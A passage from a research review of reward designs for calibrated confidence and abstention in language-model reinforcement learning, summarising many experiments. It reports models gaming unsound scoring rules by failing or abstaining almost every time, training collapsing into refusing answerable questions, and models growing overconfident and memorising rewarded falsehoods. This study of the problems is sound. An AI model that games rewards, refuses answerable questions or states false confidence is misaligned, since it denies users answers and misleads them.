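| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8 | 26.4 | 64.4 | 40.1 |

With a scoring rule alone, the model learned to fail almost every time. The two unsound combinations did little damage on BigMath and HotpotQA but a great deal on the other two datasets. The break-even points probably explain the difference. Even under the unsound rules, most questions were probably worth attempting where the outcome-only model was right about two times in three, but many were not where it was right only 42% of the time.

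On HotpotQA-Modified, the proportional loss in accuracy grew with difficulty, as the theory predicts. Compared with outcome-only training, the doubled Brier rule cut accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions, from 42.5% to 23.2% on medium ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. In examples from the last round of training, the model answered one question in all eight attempts, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it gave up in six of eight attempts, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

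On DeepMath-103K, the model abstained on every problem, including the easy third, which the outcome-only model answered correctly 53% of the time. The incentive alone does not explain this. It looks more like the general shift away from answering that Che and colleagues derived for abstention rewards.

Most of the sound rules, including several from the two lopsided families, stayed within about three points of outcome-only accuracy. The clear exception is the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath-103K, which reached 26.4% against 42.4% for outcome-only training. Tan and colleagues observed that models generally learn more slowly under rules near the underconfident end. They suggest that these rules favour low-confidence attempts early in training, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from. A model trained under a rule with the right optimum can therefore still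 reach that optimum late, or not at all.

Each rule's tendency to raise or lower confidence was visible in the models' stated confidences. On BigMath, the outcome-only model's stated confidence averaged 99%, while its accuracy was 67%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 points under Overconfidence-1000, by 2 points under correctness minus Brier and by half a point under the hybrid. These tendencies are only relative, and even the hybrid left the model 11 points overconfident on HotpotQA. The small average gaps on BigMath also hide errors that cancel out. The model trained on correctness minus Brier was 9 points underconfident on the easy problems and 19 points overconfident on the hard ones.

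### Checks on other models

When the HotpotQA-Modified experiment was repeated on two other small models, the doubled Brier rule also reduced accuracy, from 43.7% to 37.0% on Qwen 3 4B and from 39.8% to 29.8% on Gemma 4 E2B. The log rule with a point for correctness reduced Qwen's accuracy to 33.3%, but Gemma reached 42.0% under it, slightly more than with outcome-only training. A model may therefore not learn to give up even when the rule rewards it for doing so.

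Qwen 3 4B was also trained on DeepMath-103K, and neither unsound combination showed signs of hacking there. But that comparison is of little use, because more than half of the model's test replies broke the required format under three of the sound or outcome-only rewards, and accuracy was only 45.3% with the outcome-only reward, compared with 78.7% with the unsound log rule.

Before training, Qwen abstained on 27% of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, as judged by a second language model. Outcome-only training cut this to 6%, while training on correctness minus Brier left it at 25%. In theory both rewards favour guessing. But a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 under the outcome-only reward and only 0.0025 under correctness minus Brier, which may be too little to change the model's behaviour. Gemma does not fit this pattern, since its abstentions on the hard questions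 fell from 42% to 3% under correctness minus Brier.

Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the rules' incentives. Training collapsed on two Llama models under both sound and unsound rules. In a few early runs with Qwen 2.5, the average stated confidence stayed near 10% while accuracy rose. The model would explain that its answer came straight from a source and then state a confidence of 10, apparently because it read the scale as 0 to 10. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs and reported the new results.

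### Partial answers and unanswerable questions

The theory assumes one answer per question, either completely right or completely wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to later work, along with grader errors, which can distort the confidences a model learns.

They also leave open what a model should do when a question lacks the information it needs. It could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could speculate with a confidence near zero and point out what is missing. In their experiments, they mark the first reply wrong, which favours the second. They acknowledge that abstaining is more responsible in some settings. A trainer who agrees might even want the doubled Brier rule, since in theory it makes a model answer when its chance of being right is above 50% and give up otherwise. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 would move that threshold to 75%.

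## Training experiments that reward only the right answer

Questions with no answer are a convenient test of whether training discourages abstention, because "I don't know" is always an acceptable reply to them. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used such questions to compare four small open models before and after outcome-only training: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

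The models were trained on 40,007 competition mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO compares each attempt with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, while GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same question. Every problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer, but abstaining earned no reward.

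### How the unanswerable problems were made

Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini edit problems from the same collection. It could remove a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, change the question to one about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question. It chose whichever edit suited the problem, or declined if none did.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, because the list must run from 1 to 69. The edited version leaves out the starting point, so 7 is no longer the only possible answer. Erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 gives the same average. A model with ordinary outcome-only training assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers,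 and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked 300 sampled edits by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits to be sound. Deciding whether an olympiad problem is still solvable after an edit is hard, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

### Abstention before and after training

UMWP is a set of mathematical word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards. The other tests were 246 of the edited competition problems, which people had verified, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from a set called SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. The highest abstention rate after training was 16%, by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the factual questions. All other rates after training were 9% or lower.

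The models were poor at this to begin with, averaging between 0 and 20% across the three sets. Only "I don't know" in the answer box qualifies, so a model that pointed out the missing fact in its own words and then boxed a guess would count as answering.

This comparison shows that training caused the drop, because the same model was tested on the same questions before and after. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't be responsible, since these runs used PPO. (When Bereket and Leskovec rewarded models for accurate probabilities, PPO produced calibrated predictions, while standard GRPO produced overconfident ones.) But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. Every training problem had an answer, so the model could also have learned that questions of this form always have one.

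The comparison also doesn't show that the same thing happens at leading companies, which train much larger models on a much wider mix of tasks. Most of the loss of abstention may happen before reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures showing that two larger Qwen models had already lost most of their abstention after supervised training on worked reasoning.

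### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell in the table below shows two percentages, the first from ordinary outcome-only training and the second from training that included the unanswerable problems. The last column shows the average over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

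| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, edited problems | Accuracy, answerable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

The three larger models learned to abstain, but their accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest losses were on AMC23, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55% to 47%. Some of this loss may be noise, because AMC23 has only 40 problems and the 1.5B model lost ten points on it even though it barely learned to abstain.

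The results depended heavily on the proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data. At 1%, these problems had little effect. At 30%, even the 1.5B model abstained on about 90% of problems in the unanswerable sets. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

### What the replacement teaches

The replacement changes the training data as well as the reward. On a problem labelled answerable, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model estimates a chance q that a problem is flawed, and a chance p that its answer would be right if the problem is answerable. Answering then earns (1 − q)p on average, and abstaining earns q. When the problem is plainly answerable, q is 0, so the model still earns more on average by answering whenever p is above 0.

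The rule therefore rewards a model for detecting flawed questions. It rewards doubt about the model's own ability only when the model can't tell whether the question is flawed. For example, if q is 10%, abstaining is better when p is below about 11%. If an edit leaves a problem solvable but the problem is still labelled as flawed, the rule also rewards the model for giving up on it. Neither effect amounts to a reward for saying "I don't know" about a solvable problem that is too hard.

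This affects what we can conclude from the factual results. Shi and colleagues take the jump on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but they tested no answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything unlike a competition problem would also score 100% on SelfAware, and the experiment could not detect this. Even if the transfer is genuine, recognizing that nobody knows the answer to a question, such as where all aliens live, is different from recognizing that one doesn't know a fact that others do, such as when a particular bridge opened.

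A separate experiment suggests that training a model to abstain on one kind of factual error doesn't easily carry over to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors about subjects the model knows little about from errors in which it recalls real associations with the subject but still gives a false answer. After supervised training to refuse questions of the first kind, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of the second kind. Confident mistakes about familiar subjects probably mislead users most.

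Later attempts to add unanswerable questions have had mixed results. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to refuse them was straightforward and did not harm other tasks. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) had much less success with search agents, models that look up information before answering. When reinforcement learning followed a supervised warm-up, making 30% of the questions unanswerable raised the refusal rate only from 0 to 0.3%. Without the warm-up, the same mix raised refusals from 0.2% to 36.7% but cut accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%.

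One likely reason for the failures is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model produces, so an agent that never refuses is never rewarded for refusing. This may also explain why the 1.5B model needed many more unanswerable problems before it learned anything from them.

### Rewarded falsehoods

Outcome-only training can also make a model more certain of particular falsehoods. GRPO reinforces the whole text of a correct attempt, including any false statements on the way to the answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models retain those statements. They trained six open models on factual questions, took false statements from the reasoning in correct attempts, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They then measured how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the update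 that rewarded it.

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. A general shift in the models' confidence would have affected both sets, so this control makes the evidence stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about the rewarded falsehoods.

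The effect was about as strong when the model had retracted the false statement later in its reasoning. It was strongest on hard questions, which fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. When one of eight attempts is correct, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65, but when seven are correct, each of them has an advantage of only +0.38. The falsehoods also became more probable as free text, so the effect was not limited to choosing them from a list. Between about a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a falsehood.

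### Why sampled answers become more alike

If a person asks a model the same question many times, the spread of the answers roughly indicates the model's uncertainty. Outcome-only training tends to narrow that spread. Suppose that, given the model's information, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the first answer raises the average to 0.60, so training rewards the model for repeating that answer, even though it is still only 60% likely to be right.

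*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* goes further and states that the best policy puts all its probability on a single complete response. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns full reward. The training process is probably what narrows the wording as well as the answers. It can reinforce a correct response only when the model produces it, so it most often reinforces the correct responses that are already common.

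In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct final answers a model gave to each mathematics question over a whole training run, and compared this with the count from an equal number of samples from the untrained model. The model in training gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions it had not yet solved. An outcome-only reward does not directly favor any answer the model gives to an unsolved question, so the loss of variety must have carried over from questions the model did solve.

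Several studies have measured what is lost:

- In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the share of problems from the MATH-500 set that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 95.2% to 92.2%, although its accuracy on single attempts rose.
- Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained one model to give a single medical diagnosis and another to list three. In 30 answers per patient, the first produced about four different diagnoses and the second about eight.
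- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that Qwen3-4B began 16 responses to a competition problem in 15.6 different ways on average before training and in 3.2 ways afterwards.

A model can solve more problems even as its wording narrows. In the last of these experiments, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 30% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid that used the trained model's preferred word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The hybrid kept about 90% of the gain in accuracy, and in 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the loss of variety was therefore unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

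### What agreement between samples still shows

In the example with a 60% answer and a 40% answer, about six of ten samples from the original model would give the 60% answer, which matches its chance of being right. After training, all ten would agree, and the person asking would see no sign of doubt.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that agreement among a model's samples is a good measure of confidence for models that have only been pretrained. When such a model gave the same short answer in 70% of samples, it was right about 70% of the time. They attribute this to the pretraining objective, which is a log scoring rule applied to each next word. Under that objective, a model that gave an answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time could improve its score by giving that answer less often, whereas an outcome-only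 reward doesn't correct this mismatch.

Many of the models with further training were overconfident by this measure. This is only indirect evidence about outcome-only rewards, because the one comparison within a single family of models involved training on human preferences. Written reasoning also made agreement match accuracy less closely in models with no further training, and sometimes their samples agreed less often than their accuracy warranted. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more consistent even when its weights do not change. Agreement is still somewhat informative. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), it correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations tested, but never above 0.6.

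### When calibration did not worsen

The confidence that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports rising from 0.88 to 0.98 was the probability the model gave to its own text, not confidence stated in words. The same experiment on Qwen3-8B measured both, and the results, averaged over five mathematics sets, do not all agree. "Overconfidence" counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

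| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Text probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated in words, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated in words, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE improved on both measures, and stated confidence became less overconfident, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Accuracy rose by 11 points, while adding ECE to accuracy suggests that stated confidence rose from roughly 90% to 95%. AUROC fell on both measures, so the trained model's confidence was less useful for identifying its wrong answers. For stated confidence, AUROC ended close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

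The format of the answer can also affect calibration, even when the reward doesn't include it. In the medical experiment by Puri and colleagues, the model trained to give one diagnosis had an ECE of 0.34. The model trained to list three had an ECE of 0.16 for its first choice, although its reward also counted only correct diagnoses. Writing down the alternatives may have made it harder for the model to claim near certainty for one of them. On programming tasks, the same change lowered ECE only from 0.56 to 0.54.

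*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that training settings matter. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. During GRPO training on mathematics, the model became overconfident, as both right and wrong responses became more probable and the gap between them shrank. Jin and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized entropy. Penalizing entropy increased the overconfidence, while rewarding it reduced the overconfidence, with larger rewards having a larger effect.

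Another run adjusted this term continually to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose, and ended higher than in the run without the term. Relaxing the limit on how much an unlikely word's probability can rise in one update also prevented the collapse.

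## Training experiments that pay for "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues gave points for "I don't know" only on problems they had labelled unanswerable. An abstention reward applies to every question, so a model can also gain by abstaining when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple abstention reward on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

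Suppose GRPO compares only two attempts at the bridge question, "I don't know" and a wrong year. The outcome-only rule in this experiment gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so both attempts score −1. Their average is −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the abstention reward, the scores are 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong year gets −1.

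In a larger group, an abstention has a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber right ones and a negative advantage if the reverse is true, which is how the rule's 50% threshold affects the model during training. For example, in a group with three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.125, so training slightly favours abstaining.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

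Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. In some tests the model could consult retrieved documents, and in others it had to rely on memory. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Test | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG, with documents | Outcome-only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama, CRAG, with documents | Abstention reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
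| Qwen, average of four sets, from memory | Outcome-only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, average of four sets, from memory | Abstention reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Llama's wrong answers fell by half, while its accuracy fell by fewer than four points. Qwen also made far fewer errors, but it lost more than a third of its right answers. The two models were about equally selective, since right answers made up about 15% of the total drop in answers for each. Qwen lost more right answers because it had to give up far more answers when it had no documents to consult.

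On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model with the abstention reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The outcome-only model was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. Scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to correctness thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the score increased, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They concluded that 0 works best because it gave the highest "truthfulness", defined as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure has the same form as the reward with 0 for abstaining, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with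 0.

### Changing the score for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1. Each cell for a model shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

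| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. When abstaining scored −0.5, even a model with no medical knowledge would lose nothing on average by guessing, and neither model abstained.

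Granite's accuracy before training plausibly explains the sharp change in its behaviour. It was 46.8% without the fifth option, so answering everything would score about −0.06 per question. This is better than −0.25 but worse than 0, and Granite began to abstain on most questions when the score for abstaining reached 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything would score 0.35 per question, which is better than any of the four scores for abstaining. Qwen never abstained on more than 41% of the questions. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

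On mathematics problems with open answers, by contrast, reinforcement learning did not teach the Granite model to abstain. Training with a score of −0.25 raised its accuracy on the MATH set from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained on the test problems. The untrained model had abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so, as with the search agents that never refused, there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce.

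Jha and colleagues therefore added a supervised warm-up in which they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a score of −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They say this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but they are comparing it with the untrained model. Compared with the model that had reinforcement learning alone, its share of right answers was 31 points lower and its share of wrong answers only 8 points lower.

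Another warm-up taught the model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong. On MATH, the abstention rate then rose closely with the score for abstaining, from 5% at −0.95 to 98% at 0.25. But accuracy never exceeded about 32%, even when the model rarely abstained, so the warm-up itself probably caused much of the loss in accuracy.

### How training collapses into constant abstention

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama and Qwen models as Wei and colleagues on 19,200 factual questions from a set called Natural Questions. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, accuracy dropped early in training and abstention rose quickly. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on everything. They call this the "abstention trap", and it develops in four steps:

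1. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Among the groups that can teach the model anything about abstaining, these are the most common.
2. In each of these groups, every abstention has a positive advantage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this advantage equally large however little an abstention earns above a wrong answer.
3. The model becomes more likely to abstain in general, including on questions it could answer. Right answers become rarer in the groups, so less of the training pushes the other way.
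4. Once every attempt in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the model stops learning.

A small reward for abstaining can have a large effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports that search agents trained without a warm-up refused 99.9% of questions when a refusal earned only 0.05. Such agents reached 62% accuracy without that reward, so refusing nearly everything scored worse than answering would have, unless a correct answer earned hardly more than 0.05.

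### A reward that depends on the other attempts

Gao and colleagues score an abstention according to whether the group contains a right answer. If it does, they treat the question as one the model can answer, so a right answer scores 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If it doesn't, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea with fixed labels, sampling 256 answers per question before training and rewarding abstention on questions where none was right. This did not improve on their simpler rule, and they attribute the result to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

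The group-dependent rule sets a threshold much lower than 50% while the model is still answering. Suppose seven of the eight attempts in a group are answers, each with a chance p of being right. If the eighth attempt is an abstention, it earns 1 with probability (1 − p)^7, the chance that all seven answers are wrong. If it is an answer, it earns 1 with probability p. Abstaining is therefore better only when p is below about 20%. The threshold rises as more of the other attempts become abstentions. It reaches 50% when only one of them is an answer and goes higher when none are, so the rule can still reinforce a drift toward abstaining.

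This probably explains why the method needs two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use an outcome-only reward, so groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on the model. The other half use the group-dependent rule, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, every question uses the group-dependent rule.

Tests with other mixtures support this design. Llama's accuracy fell to 36.0% when Gao and colleagues used the group-dependent rule from the start, compared with 42.7% for the full method. When they used only the outcome-only reward in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and the second stage could not bring them back. The results on Natural Questions, again as percentages right, wrong and abstained, were:

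| Training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Outcome-only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed abstention reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| Two-stage method | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Gao and colleagues say that their method reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy. That is true compared with the untrained models, but outcome-only training gave Llama 13.6 points more right answers than their method did. Part of the improvement over the fixed reward comes from answering more often. Qwen gained 14 points of right answers and 19 points of wrong ones, so it would score lower than the fixed-reward model if each wrong answer cancelled a right one. Llama would still score higher under that rule, because it gained 8 points of right answers and 5 points of wrong ones.

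*TIAR* adjusts the score for abstaining more gradually, from 1 when every answer in the group is wrong to 0 when half are right and −1 when all are right. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the gap between the scores for abstaining and answering is twice as large at either extreme as it is with a fixed abstention score of 0.

### Why a common safeguard does not prevent collapse

The trap Gao and colleagues describe depends partly on how GRPO computes advantages, but Che and colleagues show that a model can collapse without GRPO. Their argument about a shared tendency to answer applies to other algorithms if answering everything loses points on average and the model chooses during training whether to answer.

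Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty). If the original model answers nearly every question, this penalty pulls the trained model back toward answering, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull fades as the trained model's answers become rare. If the trained model answers with probability a, both the effect of the reward and the pull of the penalty are multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The pull also increases with the distance from the original model, but that distance grows too slowly to compensate.

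This collapse can look like progress to a trainer who watches only the average reward. A model that answers too much begins with a negative average reward, and abstaining more raises it steadily toward zero. Under the theorem's conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so doubling the time roughly halves the loss.

Che and colleagues then tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a training algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model was right only 15% to 35% of the time on four fifths of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, so the model should have learned to abstain on the hard questions and answer the easy ones.

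On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still knew the answers: when the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so it was the training signal from the hard questions that had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

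A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65. Collapse may therefore not be permanent, though few trainers would wait that long.

Che and colleagues chose a question mix that met the conditions for collapse. They restricted the model's first output to one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and did not test refusals in free text. They point out that Wei and colleagues' results do not contradict theirs, since retrieved documents plausibly make answering everything gain points overall. That explanation doesn't cover Wei and colleagues' test without documents. Their outcome-only Qwen model was right on only 35% of CRAG questions there, so answering everything would have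 lost points under the abstention reward, but the model trained with that reward still answered about a third of the questions. Collapse is therefore possible but not inevitable when answering everything loses points.

One remedy is to train the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and gives a confidence estimate, and its reward combines a Brier term for the confidence with a bonus for a correct answer. Users apply a confidence threshold only after training. With this method, the share of answers above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80% for the small model and from 42% to 98% for the larger one. The confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could state its confidence equally well in words.

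### A race between learning and giving up

A model's accuracy also changes during training, so a penalty that makes abstaining the better choice at the start may not do so later. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this on mathematics problems, using a range of penalties around a predicted critical value. In one run, the model had to be right more than 75% of the time for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed that threshold within 40 steps, and it kept answering. At four times the critical penalty, the threshold was 90%. Accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another, and the model eventually abstained even on problems it had solved every time before training.

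Chen and Li's simplified model predicts this kind of race, in which accuracy must pass the threshold before the attempts stop. Near the critical penalty, the model in the experiment was at least somewhat selective. At 1.25 times that penalty, it abstained on 11% of the held-out problems it had solved at most five times in eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. Below the critical penalty, it still answered most of the problems where its original success rate was too low to justify answering. The penalty therefore determined whether the model abstained at all much more reliably than which problems it abstained on.

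### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A model trained with a fixed penalty is equally cautious with every user. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and when a model abstained, they asked another model or asked the same one again. They also trained a single model with the penalty as part of its input, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that it responded only weakly to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li suggested that one model has too little capacity to learn the best behaviour for every penalty.

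Wu and colleagues had also failed to train one model to follow every threshold. They drew a random threshold for each mathematics problem and stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty. They blamed the failure on noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

He and colleagues repeated this experiment, saw the same failure, and identified two problems in how training used the reward. The first is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which hides the size of the penalty in any group with only two different rewards. Most groups had only one or two different rewards, so the model learned almost nothing about the threshold from them. Without the division, one wrong answer grouped with seven abstentions has an advantage of −0.10 at a threshold of 10% and −7.9 at a threshold of 90%.

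Removing the division exposes the other problem, that the penalty has no upper limit. It is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate an update. He and colleagues trained only on thresholds up to 90% and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training. In each cell below, the first number is the reward for a right answer and the second is the reward for a wrong one. An abstention always earns 0.

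| Stated threshold | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

Both columns give the same thresholds because the scaling multiplies both rewards by the same factor. The large differences at the start help the model learn to distinguish thresholds, and the smaller ones at the end keep training stable.

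Tests on Qwen3-4B-Base support this explanation. With the division restored, the abstention rates for different thresholds almost coincided again. Doubling the number of attempts per question to 16 did not fix the original method. With the starting rewards throughout, the model distinguished thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With the final rewards throughout, it failed to distinguish them. The final rewards are the same as those in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, where a right answer at a threshold of 85% earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. A model can therefore learn very little about the threshold from a rule whose optimum is exactly right.

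With the full method, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% raised the average abstention rate across eight test sets from about 19% to 49%. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When required to answer every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for an outcome-only model, so the method reduced accuracy only slightly. On competition mathematics, the model responded to threshold differences of one percentage point. This makes limited capacity an unlikely explanation for the earlier failures, although He and colleagues ran each training setting only once.

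The model followed the thresholds but did not always meet them. A model that answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right should get at least 90% of its answers right, but this one averaged 81%. The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where the model knew fewer than 5% of the answers. Accuracy there was an average of 38 points below the threshold, across ten thresholds from 0 to 90%, about the same as for the outcome-only model. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, still fell short by 37 points.

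Lack of knowledge explains why these answers were wrong, but not why the model answered instead of abstaining. Under the scoring rule used to compare the methods, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every SimpleQA-Verified question. One possible reason they didn't is that the training questions were mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. A model could learn to detect a difficult calculation or a missing paragraph without learning to detect when it hasn't memorized a fact.

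### Abstaining by topic or by knowledge

A model might also learn to abstain on a whole topic or style of question, whether or not it knows the answers. To check for this, one can take the questions the model answered before training but abstains on afterward, and see how often its original answers were right. If the model abstains by topic or style, those answers will have been right about as often as all its answers before training, but less often if it abstains based on what it knows.

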